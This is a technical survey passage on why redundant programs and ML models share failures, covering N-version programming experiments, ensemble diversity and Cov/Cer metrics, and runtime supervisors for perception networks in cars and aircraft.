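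About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. One of these was in code that checks whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle they form at one of the points. They do if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first program failed every time the second did, so comparing the two would never have exposed the second program's failures from this fault.

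Programs that share a mistake don't always fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the rounding used. This fault made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one fail on the same input only eight times. Conversely, Knight and Leveson later reported that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs. Counting identical mistakes in the code is therefore a poor substitute for running the versions on the same inputs and counting joint failures.

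### Objections and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who co-invented N-version programming, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting the result.

Critics complained that the students had worked casually and that careful development would have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in the only one of the critics' experiments with a published failure rate. They conceded that the test inputs in that experiment may have been chosen to be difficult. The critics also thought that a six-page specification left too little room for diversity. Knight and Leveson said it was short because they had left out everything about *how* to solve the problem. The critics'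 own 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which makes programs more alike.

The critics also said that their own experiments had given different results, but they had counted identical faults and never tested whether failures were independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, by a team led by Dave Eckhardt at NASA, reports such a test on 20 programs from four universities, and it also rejected independence. One of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in that work. This replication is the most convincing part of the reply, because the NASA programs were developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended.

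Mark Joseph, another former student, objected to how Knight and Leveson counted failures of a three-program vote. They counted a failure whenever two programs failed, even if the wrong outputs differed and the vote would have produced no result. Knight and Leveson answered that producing no result is also a failure, because otherwise a program that always aborts would count as perfectly reliable. Joseph's distinction is reasonable for a system with a safe fallback, because two different wrong answers lead to a rejection instead of a wrong action. However, a separate recount of the votes for each of the 241 yes/no values, where two wrong answers must match, gave the same results.

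Using students as participants remains a weakness, as it was in the critics' experiments. There is little evidence on the effect of experience. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience had failures in common with a student who had none.

Voting still helped on average in Knight and Leveson's data. The average three-program vote failed on 0.004% of inputs, about 17 times less often than the average single program. If failures had been independent, it would have failed about 600 times less often. Littlewood and colleagues add that reliability varied widely around these averages, and that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

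### The same test with coding agents

In 2026 *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of the students. The researchers gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 language models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. These 48 programs were then run on a million inputs. 27 of them never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs.

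At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. The gap was larger within a single language: the 13 Pascal programs had 419 joint failures, when fewer than three would be expected. The Python and Rust programs also had 419 each. Using different languages did little to make programs fail on different inputs. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

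Most of this came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than necessary, because a circle with the longest side as its diameter already contains all three. A smaller group of failures, in programs by one of the Gemini models, involved comparing angles under limited precision, where four of the students had also made mistakes in the 1980s.

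The researchers then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took majority votes. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. No group failed more than 419 times. Voting removed the unusual failures of the worst program but kept the mistake that many programs shared. If the programs had failed independently, the average vote would have failed less than once per million inputs.

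The study used a single specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) complements it with 224 contest-style programming problems, which twelve language models attempted in five languages. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Single programs were correct 88% of the time, and votes among five programs were correct 91% of the time.

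They compared that gain with what a vote would have gained if the programs had failed independently at the same rates. Votes among three or five programs achieved 43% or 44% of the gain expected under independence, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. Their baseline assumes that all tests are equally likely to cause a failure, which is never quite true according to Eckhardt and Lee. When they measured shared failures, they analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately to limit this problem. Some of the lost gain may still be due more to hard tests than to similar models, but the loss is the same for someone relying on the vote.

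### How many independent votes is an ensemble worth?

For more than two models, one common summary is the *effective number of votes*. Suppose *k* models have the same error rate and every pair has the same error correlation ρ. Let *v* be the variance of one model's column of ones and zeros. The share of models that are wrong on an input then has a variance of

*v*(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*

With *n* independent models, the variance would be *v*/*n*. The two are equal when

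*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

| Models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number of independent votes stays below 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, however many models are used. At a correlation of 0.3, going from five models to fifty adds less than one independent vote. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that nine leading language models used as judges provide about two independent votes. The formula for the effective number would put their correlation at about 0.44.

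The effective number measures how steady an average is, not how often a vote is right. With the hard and easy inputs from the Eckhardt and Lee example, the formula gives a very large ensemble 1.6 effective votes, which suggests it is somewhat better than one version, but its majority was slightly worse. The formula is reasonable for judging whether another member is worth the extra computation, but designers should not put *n* into the calculation for independent errors and treat the result as a residual error.

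### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

The error rates and ρ determine the co-failure rate exactly for two models, but not for three or more, even if every pair has been measured perfectly.

Suppose three models answer 1,000 yes/no questions. All three get 800 easy questions right. On the 200 hard ones, each model is wrong half the time, and knowing whether one model is wrong doesn't help predict whether any other single model is wrong. Several error patterns fit this description. The number of wrong models on each hard question might always be even (none or two), always be odd (one or three), or be anything from none to three because the models fail independently. In each pattern, all the allowed combinations of right and wrong models are equally common.

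| Models wrong on a hard question | All three wrong | Majority wrong | Unanimous answers | Wrong among unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | 0 | 150 | 850 | 0% |
| Any number | 25 | 100 | 850 | 2.9% |
| 1 or 3 | 50 | 50 | 850 | 5.9% |

In all three cases, each model is wrong on 100 questions, each pair is wrong together on 50, the error correlation of each pair is 0.44, and the models agree unanimously equally often. Yet depending on the case, a unanimous answer may never be wrong or may be wrong 5.9% of the time. Majority voting does worst in the case where unanimous answers are never wrong. The majority is then wrong on 150 questions, more than any single model. Even a complete table of pairwise correlations would not distinguish these systems.

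Pairwise figures can also mislead for real models, which don't follow parity rules. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave the same mathematics problems to 67 language models. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems. Chen then tried to predict this figure from the models' error rates and the correlations between all pairs, using a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that extends pairwise relations to the whole group. The prediction was only 2.3%. Chen attributes the gap to a few problems on which all the models fail together, a pattern that pairwise correlations do not capture.

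The measured rate is based on only 17 of 330 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. It measures how often all 67 models fail on the same problem, not how often they agree on a wrong answer, since they can give many different wrong answers to an open question. Even so, no vote or other rule that picks one of the models' answers can be right on more than 94.8% of these problems. Chen calculated this ceiling by counting the problems that every model got wrong, which requires correct answers for a test set but no assumption about how the errors are related.

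## Which differences between models reduce shared errors?

When several networks misread the same road sign, the error usually has a shared cause. They may have learned from the same wrong labels, or a lorry may hide the sign from every camera on the car. Making the networks differ in other ways does not remove that cause. Designers can vary the random initialisation, architecture, training data, training objective, form of the input and sensor, but each of these changes removes only some shared causes of error.

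### Differences in how the networks learn

Training networks from different random starts removes only the errors that arise by chance in a single training run, because the networks share a design, a set of examples and any wrong labels. Sharkey and Sharkey trained small networks to recognise two combustion faults in a ship's diesel engine from simulated cylinder pressures. Nine networks that learned from the same data with different random starts still had error correlations between 0.93 and 0.99.

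Modern networks vary more between training runs, but only if developers train each one in full. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, four separately trained digit classifiers often disagreed, while four that shared most of their weights almost never did, even on unfamiliar images. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes the same problem when several output layers share one frozen network.

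Models with different architectures don't share the errors that come from the way one design processes an image. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of classifier on photographs of ten kinds of object. The errors of two convolutional networks, the classic design for images, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of simpler networks and decision trees. However, each model had only 2,000 training images, and the researchers did not try to make the models accurate.

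The gap is smaller among larger models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. Pairs from the same architecture family had an average error correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.53 for pairs from different families. A correlation of 0.53 still limits an ensemble of any size to fewer than two effective votes.

Training networks on different data can keep them from sharing errors caused by gaps or wrong labels in one collection. If one collection has no snow-covered signs, a network trained on another may still read them. Networks can still share errors caused by conditions missing from every collection or by mistakes that all the labellers tend to make. In the diesel engine experiments, networks with separate training sets from the same simulator had error correlations from 0.17 to 0.90. Splitting one collection also gives each network fewer examples,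 which can weaken it. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that weaker networks make more errors, which are then more likely to coincide.

Developers can also train later models on the inputs that earlier ones handle badly. Aldomà, Brando and colleagues did this for German road signs in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*. A separate network decides whether to use the first model's prediction, and the images it rejects become the training data for the next model, in a chain of up to three models. The first model alone misclassified 37.5% of 12,630 test images. The full chain classified 64.1% correctly and 7.9% incorrectly, and rejected the remaining 28%.

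Most of this improvement came from rejecting images, not from the specialised models. The first check alone accepted 58% of the images, with a residual error of 9.5%. The second and third models raised the acceptance rate to 72%, but 17% of the predictions they added were wrong.

The training objective is the quantity a model is trained to improve. Most image classifiers learn to reproduce human labels, while others learn to match pictures with their captions and so don't inherit mistakes in a particular set of labels. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared each of 82 image classifiers with a standard one by counting the images that exactly one of the two got right. The count was lowest for networks that differed only in their random start, and rose for those with different training settings, architectures, objectives and data sets, in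 that order.

The standard network classified 76.5% of images correctly, and ALIGN, which was trained very differently, classified 75.5% correctly. Together they reached 83.4%. The networks that differed most from the standard one were usually trained with both a new objective and new data, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. One of them, CLIP, did better on man-made objects, while the standard network did better on nature. *MLLM-Routed Heterogeneous Ensembles for Robust Cross-Dataset Image Classification* (2026) also found that the best type of network depends on the images. In its tests, CLIP models outperformed two other families on satellite photographs.

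### Differences in what the networks receive

Altering the input removes errors that depend on its exact form. Sharkey and Sharkey trained one network on their original pressure readings and two on versions altered by passing the readings through another network. The three networks were right on 99.3%, 98.1% and 95.7% of 314 test cases, respectively, and no two failed on the same case. Selection partly explains this result, because the researchers tried several alterations and kept two that gave no joint failures.

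Altering an image cannot restore information that the sensor never recorded. For example, sharpening a photograph of a muddy sign does not reveal what the mud covers. Alterations may also fail to separate categories that look alike. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) describes an ensemble of 15 classifiers that identify malicious programs from pictures of their code, made in eight different ways. The ensemble still mistook two families of programs, Mokes and Zenpak, for each other, probably because they look similar in all eight types of picture.

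A different sensor can remove physical causes of error. Darkness, for example, affects a camera but not a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. In the diesel engine study, networks used pressure, temperature or both. Three quarters of the error correlations between networks with different inputs were within 0.05 of zero. The highest, 0.77, was between networks that both used temperature. These figures are based on very little data, since a typical network was wrong on only five or six of the 314 test cases.

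A camera and a LiDAR both miss an obstacle hidden behind a lorry, and two sensors can also share less obvious gaps. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving golf cart whose LiDAR was supposed to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In laboratory tests, the LiDAR sometimes missed these obstacles or misjudged their distance.

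Retraining can also create new shared failures. In an experiment with computer network traffic, Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a classifier on more data. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but of the 170,603 test cases, it got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. A retrained camera network might likewise stop recognising objects that the LiDAR misses, even as its average accuracy improved. The researchers did not observe this in the golf cart, but the possibility is a good reason to count joint failures again after every retraining.

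### Cov and Cer

Two measures describe how the errors of an ensemble's members overlap. *Cov* (coverage of errors) is the share of inputs on which at least one member is right, and *Cer* (certainty of accurate prediction) is the share on which all members are right. The co-failure rate is therefore 1 − Cov. The 94.8% ceiling that Chen calculated for 67 language models is their Cov.

Suppose three members read ten signs:

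| Signs | Member A | Member B | Member C | Members right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Right | Right | Right | 3 |
| 6 | Wrong | Right | Right | 2 |
| 7 | Right | Wrong | Right | 2 |
| 8 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |
| 9 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1 |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

At least one member is right on nine signs, so Cov is 90%. All three are right on five, so Cer is 50%.

A voting rule chooses among the members' answers. On sign 10, none of those answers is correct, so no voting rule can get it right. The accuracy of a vote therefore cannot exceed Cov. This limit does not strictly apply to averaging the members' scores. If the members' top choices are 30, 50 and 80, but all of them put the correct 70 a close second, 70 can have the highest average.

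A real voting rule may score far below Cov. In the example, a majority vote is right on seven signs, no better than each member alone. To reach nine, the rule would have to pick the member that is right on signs 8 and 9. Cov and Cer also don't measure whether wrong answers match, so they don't indicate how much false agreement to expect.

### Testing cameras and detectors in a simulator

Nagao and Machida, in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, adapted Cov and Cer to object detectors. Under the original definitions, a detector that misses one of ten pedestrians counts as wrong on the whole image. Their versions, Cov_OD and Cer_OD, count objects instead. Suppose two detectors process an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Cov and Cer are both 0, but Cov_OD is 2/3 and Cer_OD is 1/3. The count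 also includes false detections, which are shared errors only if every detector makes them. Both metrics are averaged over all images.

The researchers used CARLA, a driving simulator that records the true position of every object. They mounted five cameras on the front of a simulated car, up to 60 cm to either side of the centre, and took 2,000 images with each. In one set of ensembles, they ran the same detector, YOLOv8n, on images from one to five cameras. In another, they ran one to five different detectors on images from the centre camera. They then added two more versions of YOLO and tested all 21 pairs and 35 trios of the seven detectors.

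The table gives Cov_OD, Cer_OD and the mean average precision under the "any", "half" and "all" voting rules for some of these ensembles.

| Ensemble | Cov_OD | Cer_OD | "Any" | "Half" | "All" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n, centre camera only | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| YOLOv8n, five cameras | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.387 | 0.374 | 0.308 |
| Five detectors, one camera | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |
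| Three versions of YOLO | 0.869 | 0.733 | 0.487 | 0.494 | 0.431 |
| RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD | 0.947 | 0.641 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.412 |
| YOLOv8n, RetinaNet and FCOS | 0.939 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.493 |

Five detectors left fewer than half as many shared errors as five cameras (4.4% against 9.7%). This comparison is a little biased against the cameras because the researchers scored all five by where objects appear in the centre view. A correct detection from a side camera could count as an error if its box was displaced, which probably also explains why precision fell as they added cameras.

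Nagao and Machida conclude that detectors of different designs cover each other's errors better than similar ones. In support of this, the trio of YOLO versions had one of the lowest Cov_OD values among the 35 trios. But a difference in design was not enough by itself, since the pair with the lowest Cov_OD, 0.842, combined SSD with a version of YOLO.

High coverage did not guarantee good results either. RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD had the highest Cov_OD of any trio, but they did worse than RetinaNet alone (0.588) under all three voting rules. The only trio that beat RetinaNet under any rule was YOLOv8n, RetinaNet and FCOS, which ranked ninth in Cov_OD. Even when at least one member of a trio has found an object, the voting rule cannot distinguish that correct detection from a false one.

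Nagao and Machida also suggest using the two measures to choose a voting rule before testing any. They recommend "any" or "half" when Cov_OD is high and "all" when Cer_OD is high, because trios with a higher Cer_OD tended to score better under the "all" rule. That correlation only shows which trios suit the "all" rule best, not whether "all" is the best rule for them. "All" had the lowest precision for every one of the 35 trios, including the one with the highest Cer_OD. A designer might still choose it to avoid false detections.

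Their advice for adding a third detector is to choose one with a low Cer_OD when paired with each of the existing two. Starting from FCOS and SSD, this correctly selects RT-DETR. But the rule would also rank YOLOv5n above RetinaNet and YOLOv11n, which both add more coverage, because Cer_OD is low whenever a detector makes many errors, even if the others make the same ones. Since the outputs of all seven detectors are already recorded, the coverage of every trio is easy to calculate directly.

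### Is more diversity better?

Since some differences reduce shared errors, developers have tried to train the members of an ensemble to disagree. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 574 ensembles of image classifiers, most with four members, by adding a term to the training objective that either encouraged or discouraged different predictions. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. But of 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no clear effect on another 29%. Discouraging diversity left 74% of the tested large-network ensembles as good as before or better.

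To explain this, they divide an ensemble's loss into two parts:

ensemble loss = average loss of the members − diversity

The loss here is −ln *p*, where *p* is the score for the correct label, and diversity is the members' average loss minus the loss of their averaged score. Suppose two members both give the correct label a score of 0.99. Their average loss is 0.01 and their diversity is 0. If training lowers one member's score to 0.60, diversity rises to 0.03, but the average loss rises to 0.26, so the ensemble's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.23.

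Large networks are confident and correct on most images, so training them to disagree mostly harms predictions that were already right. Abe and colleagues checked the test images on which the members had become most diverse, and found that an ordinary ensemble would have been right on most of them. Training cannot target the disagreement at future errors, because no one knows in advance which images will cause them. Small networks make more uncertain predictions, which disagreement can improve. Ensembles that predict a number, such as a distance, can also benefit, whatever the size of their networks, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

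Combining different architectures avoids this damage, but it can mean leaving out better networks. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles from a pool of 304 trained networks. When the members were equally good, mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles with a single architecture. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions. Weaker networks can still be worth adding if they were trained differently enough. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with a network that was right on 82.9% of images and reached 86.7% by adding only networks with accuracies of 77.4% or less.

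Later work has looked for more useful kinds of disagreement. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* describes training members to differ in which images they represent internally as similar, which Abe and colleagues had not tested. On unfamiliar images, a simple classifier using these members' combined internal features did much better than one based on ordinary ensembles. The method brought no gain for language models. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* proposes training members to disagree only on inputs unlike the normal training data, which should preserve their confident, correct predictions. This could help detect unfamiliar inputs, but it would not help when all the members misread an ordinary-looking sign.

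Abe and colleagues' results concern the accuracy of the merged prediction, and a system that rejects inputs when its members disagree may need a different balance between individual accuracy and diversity. Suppose two similar networks are each wrong on 4% of yes/no questions, with an error correlation of 0.8, and two less similar networks are each wrong on 8%, with a correlation of 0.2. By the formula for joint errors, the similar pair agrees on 98% of questions and is wrong on 3.3% of those, while the less similar pair agrees on 88% and is wrong on 2.4% of those. Agreement between the less similar networks is therefore better evidence that an answer is correct, even though each network makes twice as many errors. But if the similar pair also rejected its least confident answers until it accepted only 88% of questions, its remaining error rate might be lower.

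## How does a supervisor judge a single prediction?

Without a second answer to compare, a supervisor has to look for other signs of error. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort supervisors by the question they answer:

- Is the system within its *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions for which its developers built it?
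- Is the input *out of distribution* (OOD), meaning unlike the training data?
- Is the input *out of model scope* (OMS), meaning that this particular model gets it wrong?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives examples from traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD) of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but a network may have seen too few training images of it. A network may also fail to learn a sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

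Researchers define OOD and OMS differently. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) treat them as two ways of testing the same supervisor. OOD tests whether it rejects strange inputs, and OMS tests whether it rejects wrong predictions. Dario and colleagues instead classify supervisors by the information they use. An OOD supervisor uses only the input, while an OMS supervisor uses the network's internal values or outputs. Under their scheme, an ensemble's agreement scores also belong to OMS.

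### Strange inputs and wrong predictions

A model can be right on strange inputs and wrong on familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs of ten kinds of object. A network classified 94% of the originals correctly, 80% at a brightness factor of two, 55% at three and 38% at four. There is no obvious brightness at which a photograph becomes "out of distribution". A supervisor that rejected every image at factor two would discard four correct predictions for each error it caught. A supervisor that accepted every original would let through the wrong predictions on about 6% of them.

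They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. In at least half of the 18 tests in which the unfamiliar images showed new categories, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

In normal use, the share of missed errors could be much larger, because novel inputs are rarer than in these tests. Suppose a network is wrong on 7% of familiar images and, unavoidably, on all images of new categories. If half the images are novel, a perfect novelty detector catches 93% of the errors. If only 1% are novel, it catches 13%, because nearly all the errors are on familiar images.

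### One mechanism of each kind

Dario and colleagues built one supervisor of each kind for a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The ODD supervisor checks whether six measurements of the aircraft's position and attitude fall within fixed ranges, without using the picture. For example, the distance to the runway must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, and the roll angle between −10 and 10 degrees. If the aircraft banks by 12 degrees, the supervisor rejects the picture even if the runway is clearly visible.

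Engineers can verify such a rule easily, but it covers only conditions that the system measures. The ODD also required clear daylight without fog or rain, which this supervisor could not check because the data set contained no weather records.

The OOD supervisor computes four properties of each picture: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. For each property, the developers fit a statistical distribution to the training pictures and mark its extremes, such as the outermost 1%. The supervisor rejects a picture if any property falls in these extremes. This check can detect glare or fog, but not an unfamiliar object in ordinary light.

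A supervisor can also check what a picture shows by using an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because its developers train it only on familiar images, the autoencoder should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The supervisor measures the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, called the *reconstruction error*, and raises an alarm if it is too large.

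*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested a supervisor based on reconstruction error. For German traffic signs, it needed a separate model for each of the 43 types, and together these took up about 26 times as much memory as the classifier. In tests with new categories, it rejected between 50% and 63% of the familiar images. This is probably largely because the threshold for each type was the average reconstruction error of its training images, which many ordinary images exceed.

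The OMS supervisor for the runway detector examines the network's internal activity. Its developers run the training pictures through the network and record the values in the last layer before the output. They keep only the values from correct detections, divide them into groups of similar ones, and note the lowest and highest value of each unit in each group. Each group's limits form a box. At run time, the supervisor accepts a detection if its values in that layer fall inside one of the boxes.

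With just two units, a box might run from 0.2 to 0.9 for one and from 1.1 to 1.8 for the other. A new detection with values of 0.5 and 2.4 falls outside, so the supervisor rejects it unless another box contains it. A single misclassified training image can make a box much larger, so the developers remove such images. In Guérin and colleagues' tests, removing them raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

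A simpler OMS check uses the network's output. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) define an *anomaly score* as 1 minus the top score, so a top score of 0.97 gives an anomaly score of 0.03. When they tested it on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar photographs, some errors had the lowest anomaly scores of all, so no threshold could have removed them without rejecting every prediction. However, they counted every prediction on an unfamiliar photograph as an error, even though some of those photographs showed kinds of animals and vehicles the network had learned.

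### A rule that covers many frames

A camera delivers many frames per second, and a pedestrian close to the car should not vanish from one frame to the next. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) describe the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME), a method for turning such expectations into rules that a supervisor can check. They tested it with a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. While an object the detector classifies as a pedestrian is within 30 metres ahead of the car, the detector's confidence must be above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The supervisor counts the frames that fall short, which takes less than 0.1% of the computing time the detector needs.

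In one run, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. This drop breaks the rule if the pedestrian is in the zone for fewer than 30 frames. In another run, glare from a low sun made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames. The supervisor raised an alarm because the pedestrian was nearby and had disappeared without leaving the zone.

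Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed without any sign of trouble in 31 of the difficult runs, and the supervisor caught 29 of these failures. With so few failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 79% to 99%. The supervisor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs, so with 95% confidence its false-alarm rate in such runs is below 3.6%, or about one needless stop in every 28 runs.

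The detection rate is also limited as evidence because Yang and Wang defined a failure as a violation of the same rule that the supervisor checks. It shows that the supervisor applies its rule reliably, but not how many dangerous errors the rule covers.

In both runs that the supervisor missed, the detector confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule for pedestrians never applied. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that forbids labelling a pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it stores every object's true identity, but a car on the road has only the detector's label.

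### Setting the alarm threshold

Designers usually set the alarm threshold according to the false alarm rate they will accept, such as 5% of correct predictions. They sort the primary model's correct predictions on validation data by alarm score. If there are 2,000 correct predictions, they put the threshold between the 100th and 101st highest scores. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas et al., 2024) describes this 5% rule as common in the research literature.

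Many studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC means a good threshold exists, but the designers still have to find it. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, makes the same point and recommends setting thresholds on separate clean data, then measuring false alarms, missed failures and how early the alarms come.

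Dang and colleagues tested 24 supervisors against nine threats, including blurred images, new categories and images deliberately altered to cause errors. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included examples of the threat being tested. But developers who have such examples would normally use them to train the model, and a supervisor is mainly meant for unforeseen threats. Adding examples of the other eight threats was not an adequate substitute, because they spread the scores of both correct and wrong predictions too widely.

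If the threat is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on ordinary data alone and choosing the threshold with the highest *g-mean*. This is the square root of the share of errors rejected times the share of correct predictions accepted. A supervisor that rejects 80% of errors and accepts 90% of correct predictions has a g-mean of √(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.85. Thresholds chosen this way gave a better balance than the 5% rule, but the g-mean does not limit false alarms. Designers who must limit a car's needless stops still need a rule that fixes the false-alarm rate.

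The false-alarm rate set on validation data may not hold in use, because correct predictions can also get high alarm scores when conditions change. Dario and colleagues' OOD supervisor rejected 19% of correct predictions on ordinary test pictures. With the same limits, it rejected 79% of them in medium artificial fog and every prediction with medium blur. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) calls such mismatches between validation and use common, and proposes a method for detecting at run time that a system has exceeded its risk limit.

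Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compared fixed and adjusting thresholds on simulated robots. The false-alarm rate varied from 8% to 23% between sets of tasks with a fixed threshold, but stayed between 8% and 9% with an adjusting one. However, when several conditions changed together, the adjusting threshold gave false alarms in 19% to 37% of successful runs.

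The adjusting threshold also had to be updated only from successful runs. When every run was used, failures raised the threshold, and the share of failures it caught on one set of tasks fell from 94% to 29%. This requirement makes the method harder to use in cars than in robots, because a robot can often detect whether it has finished a task, while a car rarely gets feedback on whether it read a sign correctly.

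### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A supervisor can make a system perform worse on familiar inputs. In Ferreira and colleagues' benchmark, a traffic-sign classifier on its own scored 0.96 on a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). Adding any of three supervisors lowered the score to between 0.50 and 0.64, because the supervisors rejected so many correct predictions. A score like this counts a needless rejection and a dangerous error as equally bad.

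Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore use three measures. In their simplest form, each is a share of all predictions:

- *Safety gain* is the share that is wrong and rejected.
- *Residual hazard* is the share that is wrong and accepted.
- *Availability cost* is the share that is correct and rejected.

In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions, the supervisor rejected 95 correct predictions and 40 of the 50 wrong ones. The safety gain is 0.04, the residual hazard 0.01 and the availability cost 0.095. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate, here 0.05. Residual hazard is slightly lower than the residual error of 1.2% because it is the ten missed errors divided by all 1,000 predictions, not just the 865 accepted ones.

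The general definitions also take severity into account. Safety gain is then the average improvement in safety due to the supervisor, and residual hazard is how far the system still falls short of one with a perfect model. Suppose the 40 errors the supervisor caught were mild (such as reading a limit of 30 as 20), with a harm of 0.1 each, and the ten it missed were serious (such as reading a stop sign as a limit of 30), with a harm of 1 each. If rejections are harmless, the safety gain is now 4/1,000 = 0.004 and the residual hazard is 10/1,000 = 0.01, so the supervisor removed only 29% of the harm even though it caught 80% of the errors.

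The table gives the three measures for Dario and colleagues' runway supervisors on 2,212 ordinary test pictures, and the acceptance rate and residual error calculated from those measures.

| Supervisor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Acceptance rate | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 20.2% |
| ODD (geometry) | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 79.5% | 19.6% |
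| OOD (picture properties) | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| OMS (boxes) | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 89.4% | 18.1% |

The ODD and OOD supervisors did little better than chance, although the safety gains look similar. Randomly rejecting as many pictures as the ODD supervisor did would have given a safety gain of 0.041. The OMS supervisor achieved nearly twice the safety gain of random rejection, but even its effect on residual error was small. In medium fog, the OOD supervisor had a high safety gain of 0.199 because it rejected most of the pictures. The network was wrong on 29% of the few it accepted, compared with 26% without a supervisor. An ODD check is still useful here because it keeps the aircraft within the conditions for which the developers have test results.

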